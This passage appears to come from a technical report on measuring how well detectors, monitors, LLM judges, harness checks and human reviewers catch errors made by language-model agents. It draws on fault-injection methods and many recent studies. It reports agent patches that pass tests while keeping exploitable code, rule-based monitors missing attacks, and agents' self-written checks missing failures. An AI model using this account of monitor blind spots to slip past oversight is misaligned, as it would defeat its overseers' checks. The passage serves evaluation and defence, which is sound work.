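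Error locators search an agent's trace, the record of its steps and tool calls, for the step that caused a failure. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) turn the trace into a graph and have a language model check it against rules, such as the rule that each action must fit the reasoning before it. They tested the method on 184 traces in which people had marked the faulty step. It found that step in 25 to 78 percent of the 126 traces from automatically generated agent systems, and in 22 to 34 percent of the 58 from hand-built ones.

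All of those traces came from failed runs, so the results measure diagnosis after detection, not how often a locator would notice a failure or raise a false alarm. If a detector catches 60 percent of failures and the locator then finds the right step in a third of those, the operator gets a correct diagnosis for 20 percent of all failures. The human labels also need careful interpretation, because they typically mark the first possible mistake, and Bi and colleagues point out that a capable agent may correct an early mistake.

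### Test suites for generated code

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It is good at detecting errors in the behaviour it exercises but cannot detect errors elsewhere. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied what tests miss when agents write or repair security-sensitive Python code. They ran seven agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 valid traces.

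The researchers called a failure silent if the code parsed and passed the available tests but still had a security weakness. A static analyser, which inspects code without running it, and a score for exploitable patterns flagged 252 candidates among the patches that passed. One researcher reviewed all of them by hand and confirmed 170. The researchers rated 22 of these as critical. In one case, an agent had to repair a program that built a shell command from user input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

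It is tempting to read the 170 as a miss rate of 16.5 percent, but that is the share of all traces with a confirmed silent failure. The miss rate is the share of flawed patches that the tests let through, which also requires the number of flawed patches that the tests rejected. If that number is X, then

DC ≤ X / (X + 170)

Coverage would be at most 37 percent with 100 rejected patches and at most 64 percent with 300. These are upper limits because nobody reviewed the patches that passed the tests and raised no flag. Bai and colleagues call their count conservative for this reason.

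Of the 252 cases that the static checks flagged, 170 (67 percent) were confirmed as correct, although 39 of those were partial repairs whose danger was less certain. A second reviewer recoded 35 cases, and agreement on whether a case was a real failure was 0.63, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers also chose tasks partly to fill out their list of failure types, so even the 16.5 percent does not represent any operational profile. The study does show that the tests missed an entire class of error. Running them more often would not have helped, because they contained no hostile inputs.

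### Rule-based monitors of tool calls

A rule-based monitor checks an agent's sequence of tool calls for forbidden patterns. For example, a rule might flag an agent that looks up an account balance and then makes a transfer within five steps. Such rules take little compute, are easy to inspect, and always give the same result for the same sequence.

Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, derived eight rules from attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini in simulated banking and office tasks. The same attacks then went to agents running seven other models. The monitor's recall varied enormously, as these results for five of the eight models show:

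| Model behind the agent | Highest recall possible with eight rules, by Zhang's calculation | Observed recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 6% |

Zhang explains the variation by how widely the attacks are spread across patterns. If each rule catches exactly one pattern, n rules can catch at most the combined share of the n most common patterns. Eight rules can catch nearly everything when one pattern accounts for 96 percent of attacks, but at most 20 percent when there are 40 equally common patterns.

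The arithmetic is correct, but it explains less than it seems to. When Zhang derived new rules from attacks on the Gemini agent, recall did not improve, although the calculated limit allowed another 21 points. The limit is also doubtful. Zhang grouped the 135 attacks that the monitor missed on that agent, and the seven largest groups contain 40 percent of them, more than the 27 percent that eight rules could supposedly catch. The limit also depends on each rule covering only one pattern, but a rule against paying any account the user hasn't named would cover many.

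The recall figures estimate coverage only for deliberate attacks. An agent that misreads an invoice and pays the wrong amount may make the same sequence of calls as one that pays the right amount, so the monitor may miss the error. Zhang switched off two of the monitor's eight rules because they flagged more than 5 percent of harmless tasks, and this lowered recall by roughly 20 to 28 points.

Rules and the test sets used to approve agents can only cover dangers that someone has thought of. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, audited three such test sets in 12 simulated environments. For each unsafe case in a test set, a language model wrote a rule that would have prevented it. The researchers gave the agent a condensed list of these rules, generated new scenarios with the same tools, and counted how many still ended in unsafe behaviour. In one of these unsafe scenarios,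 the agent replied to the correct invoice email but took the payment link from a different, forwarded message.

Overall, more than 20 percent of the new scenarios remained unsafe. The rate ranged from 13 to 78 percent for GPT-4o-mini, depending on the environment, and from 7 to 13 percent for GPT-5 in the five environments where it was tested. This "uncovered rate" differs from a detector's miss rate because the rules were instructions to the agent, not an independent check on it, and because the denominator includes scenarios that were never dangerous. The scenarios also came from a model searching for unsafe cases. The main judge of safety was another model with an accuracy of 91.5 percent, so its errors could account for much of the GPT-5 result. The audit is better evidence that the test sets have gaps than of how large those gaps are.

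### Combining results by failure mode

Each detector is good at some errors and poor at others, so an engineer who wants one figure for a component has to combine them by failure mode, as in an FMEDA. Let wᵢ be the share of dangerous errors that belong to mode i, and cᵢ the share of that mode that the detectors catch. Then

DC = Σ wᵢ cᵢ

Suppose a component that drafts maintenance reports makes three kinds of dangerous error:

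| Failure mode | Share of errors | Caught | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, such as a miscopied digit | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Invented sources | 30% | 70% | 21.0% |
| Misread instructions | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 70.5% |

A simple average of the three detection rates would be 58 percent, which is too low because the detectors are best at the most common error. Effort is best spent on misread instructions, which account for only a fifth of the errors but 18 of the 29.5 percentage points that go undetected. Detecting half of all misread instructions would raise coverage by 8 points, while perfecting the check for slips would add 2.5.

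The shares have to come from a random sample of the component's own errors, because they affect the result as much as the detection rates do. Published detection rates may not apply to a different task; the 92 percent for a judge with source documents, for example, does not apply to a task that has none. Running several detectors on the same outputs also raises the false alarm rate. Four detectors that each independently flag 5 percent of correct outputs would together flag about 18.5 percent.

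Some errors in the sample will fit none of the listed modes. If these make up 10 percent of the total and the other 90 percent divide as before, coverage is 0.9 × 70.5, or about 63.5 percent. The unlisted errors count as undetected because nobody has measured whether the detectors catch them. The detectors may well catch some, and coverage would be 73.5 percent if they caught them all. But engineers design checks for the errors they know about, so the checks are likely to miss the unlisted ones, and assuming an average detection rate for them would be unjustified. The security study's silent failures were unlisted errors of this kind, and the tests had no inputs that could reveal them.

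### Common-cause failure and correlated errors

A second detector helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. Hardware engineers measure such common-cause failures with the β-factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable the redundant one. IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating β by scoring, among other things, how well separated and how different the two components are.

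Even a small β matters. Take two of the invented transmitters, either of which can trigger the shutdown, with a yearly test. Their average probability of failure on demand is approximately

PFDavg ≈ (λDU × T)²/3 + β × λDU × T/2

The first term is the chance that both fail independently, about 0.0000006. With a β of 5 percent, the second term is 0.000033, more than fifty times as large, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared failures.

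Language models seem to share far more of their errors than the 1 to 10 percent typical of hardware. The ten judges with overlapping errors in the study by Hossain and colleagues were five small open models with two prompts each. The strongest models' errors overlapped even more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each chose the better of two responses 91 to 93 percent of the time. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong on 8 percent of items, independent errors would coincide on 0.64 percent. Multiplying by 7.7 gives 4.9 percent of items that both get wrong, so when one judge is wrong, the other is wrong too about 60 percent of the time.

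If two detectors each miss 20 percent of errors independently, both miss only 4 percent, so their joint coverage is 96 percent. With that 60 percent as β, they share misses on 12 percent of errors and independently both miss another 0.6 percent, which lowers their joint coverage to about 87 percent. The 60 percent may be somewhat too high for this purpose, because if 2 percent of the reference labels are wrong, judges that answer those items correctly will all appear to err together.

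Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found similar overlap among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some of the excess must come from wrong options that look plausible to anyone. But the rate was higher for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even from different companies.

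Shared wrong answers directly lower a judge's coverage. Suppose the judge answers each question itself and flags any reply that differs from its own. It misses an error only when it makes the same one, so

miss rate = (share of the model's errors on which the judge is also wrong) × (share of those on which both give the same answer)

If the judge is also wrong on 40 percent of the model's errors, and the two give the same answer in 60 percent of those cases, the judge misses 24 percent of the errors. With random agreement, it would miss 13 percent. Kim and colleagues observed the effect of this agreement when they used one model's answers to grade the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

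The extreme case is a judge identical to the model it checks. Jin and colleagues had each of six models check wrong answers from all six, with the source of each answer hidden. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had produced it. If a judge catches 50 percent of other models' errors, that increase in odds would reduce its coverage of its own errors to between 30 and 10 percent.

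Some studies find less overlap. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a larger Llama model consistently repeated only 9.6 percent of one Qwen model's self-consistent errors. Their questions were not multiple choice, which leaves more ways to be wrong, and the percentage is a share of all those errors, including ones the Llama model did not make at all. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, was unusually strict on coding and treated optional conditions as requirements.

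Two judges can have a low overlap without being independent. If overlap means the errors both judges make divided by all the errors that either makes, two independent judges that are each wrong 15 percent of the time would overlap by about 8 percent. An overlap of 16 percent would then be twice what chance predicts. If each were wrong 30 percent of the time, chance would predict about 18 percent.

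Using a different kind of model as the judge is a reasonable precaution, but the judge may still repeat the errors of the model it checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, although disagreement among the human raters may explain part of this. Independent judges can also be poor at detecting errors. In *EngTrace* (2025), which tests engineering calculations, excluding the judge that came from the tested model's family barely changed the scores. Yet in the solutions of all but one model, the judges accepted 90 to 97 percent of the incorrect steps they examined.

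The safest approach is to measure a judge's coverage on the errors of the model it will check, because the result then accounts for errors the two share. For a second detector, the useful figure is how many of the existing detector's misses it catches, since its coverage of all errors would overstate the benefit.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Coverage leaves out both how often the model errs and how many correct outputs the detector blocks. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that include them. Safety gain is the hazard that a monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost because of the monitor. In the simplest version, every error is equally dangerous and every rejected correct output is an equal loss. Each measure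 is then a share of all inputs:

- safety gain (SG) = errors rejected / all inputs
- residual hazard (RH) = errors accepted / all inputs
- availability cost (AC) = correct outputs rejected / all inputs

Coverage is SG/(SG + RH), and the false alarm rate is AC/(1 − SG − RH). Residual hazard (RH) corresponds to pDU, the probability of an undetected dangerous error per demand.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the simple version to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the planned range for a landing. Another rejects images whose brightness, colour or level of detail is unusual compared with the training images. A third compares the network's internal values with those from its correct detections.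 The 2,212 test images were synthetic, so the true position of every runway was available:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Flight position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
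| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the network's errors and reduced availability by about 0.3. Their separate gains sum to 0.127, not far above their combined gain of 0.097, so they mostly catch different errors. Dario and colleagues nevertheless consider the availability too low for a safety-critical system.

The three monitors together accept 59 percent of images, and 17.7 percent of those still contain an error, compared with 20.2 percent when there is no monitor. The monitor of internal values alone accepts 89 percent, with errors in 18.1 percent of them. Adding the other two therefore removes many more errors, but mostly because it rejects many more images, and an accepted image is only slightly more likely to be free of errors. The extra rejections are worthwhile if the aircraft can do without those images, for example because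 another instrument supplies its position.

When the researchers added heavy noise to the images, the monitor of image properties reached 100 percent coverage by rejecting every image. Its safety gain was 0.816 and its availability cost was 0.184.

The full definitions by Guerin and colleagues also account for some errors being worse than others. They compare the expected safety of the whole system with and without the monitor, so safety gain can be negative if false alarms cause dangerous reactions, such as needless emergency braking. In the pressure-limit example, the detectors caught 30 of 40 dangerous entries. Suppose those 30 were each only 1 bar too high, while the ten they missed were far too high and ten times as harmful. If each missed entry counts as 1 unit of harm and each caught entry as 0.1, the detectors removed 3 of 13 units, or 23 percent of the harm, even though they caught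 75 percent of the errors.

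## Experiments with planted errors

Measuring detectors on a model's own errors takes a lot of reading, because someone has to find the errors first. If 2 percent of the plant's entries are wrong, engineers have to judge about 15,000 of them to support a claim of 99 percent coverage. They can avoid most of that work by planting errors, for example by changing 300 correct pressure limits to wrong ones, because they then know which entries the detectors should flag. But this only measures how well the detectors catch the engineers' errors, and the model's own errors may be harder to catch.

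### Fault injection in dependable computing

The method comes from dependable computing, the study of computers that have to keep working when a part fails. Waiting for enough natural faults would take years, so researchers cause faults deliberately (fault injection), as in the bit-flip trials described earlier. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, explained how to estimate coverage this way and tested a network of four computers from the European project Delta-4. Each computer had a network controller that had to disconnect itself if it detected an internal fault.

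In each trial, the researchers forced up to three pins on one controller's chips to a fixed 0 or 1 while the computers exchanged messages. Current sensors showed that 93 percent of these faults caused an error. The researchers excluded the others, which had no effect, perhaps because a pin already carried the forced value, since there was no error to detect. For each fault that caused an error, they recorded whether the controller detected it, how long detection took, and whether the other three computers kept working correctly.

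The experiments consisted of nearly 20,000 trials of about five minutes each. The final version of the network tolerated all but 18 of 4,019 effective faults, for a coverage of 99.55 percent (95 percent interval 99.34 to 99.70). An early version had reached only 85 percent. Even with so many trials, the most important prediction was imprecise. Under favourable assumptions, the network would run 800 to 4,000 times as long as a single computer before its first failure. That prediction depended mainly on five of the 18 faults, which had also disconnected all three healthy computers.

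Arlat and colleagues treat coverage as a function of time. If the detectors have flagged N(t) of n effective faults by time t, then

C(t) = N(t)/n

The researchers have to stop watching eventually, and any fault detected later counts as missed, so the coverage estimate tends to be too low. Arlat and Crouzet (1996) add in *Estimation of time-dependent coverage* that a system's dependability is sensitive to how quickly it handles faults as well as to how many it handles. Suppose detectors flag 40 of 100 planted errors before the agent's next step and 80 by the end of the task. Coverage is 80 percent if someone can still undo the agent's actions at the end, but 40 percent if the next step is an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

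The researchers also recommend drawing both the faults and the workload from the distributions expected in real use. When that isn't practical, experimenters can inject each kind of fault separately and weight the results afterwards. *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations* (Powell, Cukier and Arlat, 1996) develops the statistics for such divided samples. The weighting works as it did for the failure modes of the component that drafts maintenance reports. Engineers can use planted errors to measure the detection rate for each kind of error, but they need real errors to learn how common each kind is.

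Weighting corrects the mix of error types, but not differences between planted and natural errors of the same type. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, explain when such differences are likely to matter. Cosmic rays cause random faults in chips, and a stronger beam of the same radiation causes the same kinds of fault in the same places, only more often. Coverage measured under the beam should therefore hold in normal use, provided that a second fault rarely occurs while the system is still handling the first. There is no equivalent way to produce natural software design faults more often, so an experimenter has to invent them, and the chance that an invented fault goes undetected "may be totally unrelated" to the chance for a real one. In principle, coverage in use could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, whatever the experiment found.

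A bit flip in the hardware running a language model is like the cosmic-ray fault, but a semantic error is much closer to a design fault. Popov and Strigini also warn against averaging coverage over the inputs instead of over the errors. In the earlier example of typed and handwritten reports, averaging over the inputs would give a coverage of 84 percent instead of 75 percent.

Fault injection is still considered useful for debugging and as a minimum test of competence. Operators can also plant errors in a live system to check that its guards still respond. A detector that misses a crude planted error will probably also miss subtler natural errors of the same kind, but catching the planted error is only weak evidence that it will catch the natural ones.

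### Agents whose tools return wrong results

An agent can act as its own detector if it notices that a tool has returned something wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this by planting faults in the results that agents received, with one fault in each faulty trial. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated file systems, travel bookings, share trading and other services. There were four kinds of fault. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced explicit error messages. With the fourth kind, the call succeeded but the test software changed a number in the result by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. A pressure limit of 16 bar, for example, might have become 20.

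The 1,920 trials used six models: a reasoning version and an ordinary version each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. As in the Delta-4 tests, Kraishan excluded trials in which the fault had no effect. For example, a missing tool matters only if the agent tries to use it, which happened in 71 percent of the missing-tool trials.

A language model that was not told whether there was a fault then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan also classified 92 of the trials by hand and agreed with the judge on 85.9 percent of them. The agreement was 0.69 after correction for chance.

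| Tool result | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | Corrected for the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 306 | 26.8% | |
| Explicit error message | 936 | 91.3% | 88% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 44% |

The correction in the last column is necessary because the agents reported problems in more than a quarter of the trials where nothing was wrong. Some of their complaints in the faulty trials must have been just as unrelated to the fault. The Rogan-Gladen formula, used earlier for graders' mistakes, also removes these complaints. If b is the baseline rate, then

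share of faults noticed = (observed rate − b)/(1 − b)

For the wrong values, this gives (0.588 − 0.268)/(1 − 0.268), or 44 percent. The formula assumes that unrelated complaints and the judge's mistaken reports of complaints are equally common with and without a fault. That may not be quite true, because Kraishan measured the baseline halfway through a task, while the wrong values typically appeared at the second step. The baseline also has a 95 percent interval of 18 to 37 percent. That uncertainty alone means coverage of wrong values could be between 35 and 50 percent. An agent that noticed a wrong value but wrote nothing about it counts as having missed it.

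The baseline is also a high false alarm rate. If 2 percent of a tool's results were wrong, only about 4 percent of the agents' complaints would be about a wrong result, so an operator would soon stop reading the complaints.

The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Kraishan also tried prompting the two Claude models to check every result. They noticed 59.6 percent of wrong values with this instruction and 60.6 percent without it.

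The wrong values barely affected the final state of the simulated services. An agent given a wrong value left the services in the same state as in a fault-free run 60.4 percent of the time, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3 percent of the time. However, this comparison can miss errors. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and passes it on to the user, the bank's records don't change, so a script that compares those records will not find the error.

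### Warnings, permission to abstain and enforcement

Lundteigen credits a detected failure only if somebody resolves it in time or the detection itself forces a safe state. An experiment in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) shows how much that condition matters for agents. Some APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from one another, ignore a misspelled filter in a request and return a count that is much too high, with a status code that means success. Of the 15 public research APIs tested, 11 had at least one such silent fault, and one count was 691 times too large.

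The researchers compared remedies on their own test services, where they could plant faults and knew every correct answer. An agent had to count how many of the 400 records in a catalogue met two or three conditions. The researchers planted six types of fault, all of which persisted when the agent repeated the request.

The detector checks whether the counts of matching and non-matching records add up to the total. Suppose the catalogue has 150 liver samples, of which 60 are frozen. A working API reports 60 frozen liver samples and 90 that are not frozen, which add up to 150. An API that ignores the condition "frozen" reports 150 both times, which adds up to 300. The harness, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, sends the extra requests, so the check needs neither the correct answer nor another language model.

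The researchers then varied what happened after a failed check. These are the averages for seven open models, with the lowest and highest model in brackets:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers when the API is faulty | Correct answers when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% (32 to 87) | 84.9% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% (19 to 87) | 86.3% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% (0 to 59) | 83.5% |
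| Withhold the count | 1.7% (0 to 3.7) | 84.9% |

The agents responded to the warnings but still gave wrong answers. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40 percent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Permission to abstain helped a great deal on average, but at least one model still gave wrong answers in 59 percent of faulty runs. Permission to abstain made almost no difference when there was no check.

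In a separate test, a language-model judge that received the results of the extra requests flagged 82.4 percent of the faulty runs and 13.9 percent of the fault-free ones. By the usual definition, its coverage was about 82 percent. But when the judge could only advise, the agents reported the flagged count in 77.4 percent of flagged runs, and 71.2 percent of all answers in the faulty runs were wrong. When the harness blocked what the judge flagged, the share of wrong answers fell to 6.1 percent. Blocking without the results of the extra requests still left 70.8 percent of answers wrong. An engineer should therefore give a detector no coverage credit until its flag reliably stops the output.

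Warnings had very different effects on three newer models from OpenAI. With no check, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of wrong answers, at 89.4 percent, but a warning reduced this to 11.3 percent. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the warning only lowered the rate from 62.3 to 53.9 percent, and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate rose from 59.0 to 63.2 percent. Withholding the count left all three at 1.4 percent or less. Warnings also lowered the models' average accuracy in fault-free runs from 92.1 to 71.8 percent.

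Withholding prevents wrong answers but rarely produces right ones. In 95.8 percent of faulty runs, the agents replied that the count could not be determined, and correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent. This is a safe failure if someone can get the count elsewhere. Because faults are less common in practice than in the test, the researchers calculated results for a mixture in which a quarter of tasks involve a fault. Unguarded agents then answer 90 percent of tasks and get 24.6 percent of those answers wrong. With withholding, they answer 67 percent and get 3.3 percent of those wrong.

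### Runtime checks written by agents

Agents increasingly write programs that then run without them. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) asked whether the checks that agents put into such programs detect later failures. In the main tests, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote programs for two arcade games (Seaquest and Kangaroo), a survival game (Craftax), a simulated web service that needs more or fewer servers as demand changes (autoscaling), and a daily report compiled from several apps (AppWorld). It improved each program over several rounds. It was instructed to write down the assumptions behind its rules and to check them at every step.

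The researchers then changed the environment in ways that left the task possible. They counted a program as failed if it lost more than half of its original score, except in AppWorld, where a day failed unless the whole report was correct. A detector missed a failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of the test runs. For comparison, they tried a simple rule that raises an alarm when the number of successes falls below half its normal level, and a general monitor that learns the normal range of many recorded statistics. In each cell, the first figure is the share of failures missed and the second is the share of programs that still worked after a change but set off the alarm anyway:

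| Task | Failures | Codex's own checks | Success rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% / 23% | 7% / 11% | 5% / 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% / 8% | 9% / 0% | 18% / 58% |
| Autoscaling | 25 | 64% / 13% | 8% / 0% | 0% / 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% / 0% | not available | 61% / 40% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% / 32% | 25% / 7% | 0% / 100% |

Codex's checks missed more than half of the failures in four of the five tasks. In Seaquest, for example, the player's submarine has to pick up divers, and one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test and the program raised no alarm even though it rescued nobody.

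The general monitor missed few failures in the arcade games and autoscaling, but it reacted to nearly any change, harmful or not. The success rule did better overall wherever the program could detect whether it had succeeded. In AppWorld, the program had no signal showing whether its report was correct, and most language-model components also lack such a signal.

New programs written by Codex missed far fewer failures when the instructions included a paragraph explaining that only a failed check would call the agent back. In Seaquest, misses fell from 69 to 6 percent, while alarms on working programs rose from 11 to 12 percent. In AppWorld, misses fell from 95 percent to zero, and alarms on working programs rose from zero to 9 percent. In Seaquest, Codex had added a check that rescues keep happening, and in AppWorld it compared the answers to independent requests. Three open models given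 the same paragraph still missed 84 to 100 percent of failures in AppWorld.

When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 161 of the 169 failures that had raised no alarm in Seaquest, autoscaling and AppWorld. This count includes programs that had no checks at all.

The percentages are less precise than they look, because failures of the same program or under the same change are not independent. Allowing for this, the 95 percent interval for Codex's miss rate in Kangaroo runs from 13 to 91 percent. Five changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures across all program formats. The difference between Codex's checks and the success rule is more reliable, since both had to detect the same failures.

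### People as the check

The standard's diagnostic coverage includes only automatic diagnostics, so a person who reviews a model's drafts is a separate layer of protection. Researchers can measure that layer in the same way, by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many the reviewers correct.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area would catch errors planted in AI-generated replies to patients. Each physician received 18 patient messages with draft replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit a draft before sending it. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed an average of 66.6 percent of the faulty drafts, which puts the coverage of their review at about 33 percent. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each faulty draft,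 and only one physician addressed all four. Even so, 90 percent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 percent agreed that they were safe to use.

If the plant's detectors missed ten wrong limits per 1,000 reports and reviewers caught a third of those, six or seven would still reach the technicians. The number may be higher, because the errors that the detectors miss could also be the ones that people find hardest to see.

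Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and did not come from a language model, but people who review a language model's output have a similar task, since they also judge plausible suggestions that may be wrong.

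Reviewers can do worse with a model than without one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. People also defer to a model more when its output is harder to verify. Explanations don't reliably prevent this deference, and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

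The same design can measure the effect of time pressure or of a warning. The plant could insert the same errors for all reviewers but give half of them two minutes per report and the other half ten, or tell only some of them that the drafts contain errors. It should also include error-free drafts and count how many the reviewers wrongly change. In these trials, the share of faulty drafts was 22 percent for the physicians and 30 percent for the radiologists after the first ten images. This share matters because a reviewer who meets one wrong entry in a hundred may well be less alert.

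### Whether planted errors are easier to catch

Kraishan's simulated tools sometimes produced genuine error messages, such as a failed login or an insufficient balance. The agents acknowledged 90 percent of these and 91.3 percent of the planted error messages, so planted errors seem to be a fair substitute for genuine ones when the error is explicit. The experiment can't show whether the same is true of wrong values, because the tools returned those only when Kraishan planted them.

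Measured coverage depends considerably on who designs the planted errors. Cao and colleagues wrote nine of the Seaquest changes themselves, and Codex's checks caught 61 percent of the resulting failures. The checks caught only 41 percent of the failures from the other changes, which came from separate sessions with no access to the programs or their results.

Dip and colleagues found a larger difference when they wrote six new types of fault after finishing their method. They ran 216 tasks through the harness without a language model. The faulty API gave a wrong count in 132 of them, and the harness withheld 79 of these, or 60 percent. On the original fault types, withholding had cut wrong answers by 98 percent. The harness also withheld 43 of the 84 counts that happened to be correct. The tests differed in more than fault type, because only the earlier one used agents, but a detector is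 likely to look best on faults its designers had in mind.

None of these new faults and changes occurred naturally, so the comparisons show only that some planted errors are easier to catch than others. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to a model's natural errors. In the study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. In 48 cases the physician had the right answer and the model a wrong one, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them, or 65 percent. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that one did. The sources may not have caused the whole difference, because a physician who already found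 the wrong answer convincing may also have read the source more favourably.

Clinicians do even better at correcting speech recognition errors. In *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, their corrections cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, a reduction of about 88 percent. Omissions may be especially hard to spot, according to the review, because the reader has to recognise that something is missing.

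Both results are far better than the 33 percent for planted errors in patient messages, but they don't show that natural errors are easier to catch. The dermatology physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the model's, and the 65 percent covers only cases where that answer was right. A clinician who reads a transcript of their own dictation remembers what they said. A physician who reviews a draft reply has no earlier answer or memory of their own words to compare it with.

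A fair comparison needs planted and natural errors of the same kind, in the same task, with the same detectors. Suppose the detectors catch 80 percent of planted misreadings. The engineers check a random sample of the model's entries and find 20 natural misreadings, of which the detectors had flagged 12, or 60 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 81 percent, so the detectors might be just as good on natural errors. With 120 flagged out of 200, the interval would narrow to between 53 and 67 percent, and the engineers would know that the planted misreadings were too easy to catch. They would also have enough natural misreadings to estimate coverage for that kind of error directly, and they could reuse the 200 reports as a more realistic test whenever they change a detector.

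## How coverage changes when the model changes

The 200 natural misreadings are a good test for a new detector as long as the same model keeps writing the entries. When the plant upgrades the model, the new version makes different errors, and the coverage engineers measured on the old errors may no longer hold.

### The argument for multiplying

Engineers would save a lot of work if they could test a model and its detectors separately. Suppose the model gets 1 percent of entries wrong and the detectors catch 90 percent of those, so one entry in 1,000 is an undetected error. To observe 30 undetected errors, engineers would have to judge about 30,000 entries. With separate tests, they could estimate the error rate from 3,000 entries, test the detectors on a few hundred known errors, and multiply the error rate by the miss rate. After a model upgrade, they would measure only the new error rate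 and reuse the old coverage figure, since the detectors would be unchanged.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, describe this reasoning for self-driving cars and call it illusory. Popov and Strigini had explained why in 2010. A detector checks the model's outputs, and two models that receive the same reports produce different outputs. Coverage is therefore a property of the component and detector together, and it can't be defined without specifying the component.

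Multiplying can go wrong even for a single version. Let θ(x) be the probability that the model makes a dangerous error on input x, and C(x) the probability that the detectors catch such an error. If E stands for the average over all inputs, then

P(undetected error) = E[θ] × (1 − E[C]) − Cov(θ, C)

The last term is the covariance, which is negative if detectors do worst on the inputs that cause the most errors. In the example of typed and handwritten reports, where average coverage over the inputs was 84 percent, multiplying the averages gives 0.64 percent undetected errors, but the true figure is 1 percent because the covariance is −0.0036. Popov and Strigini point out that the sign of the covariance is unknown in advance, so the product isn't a reliable upper or lower bound.

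### Fewer errors, lower coverage

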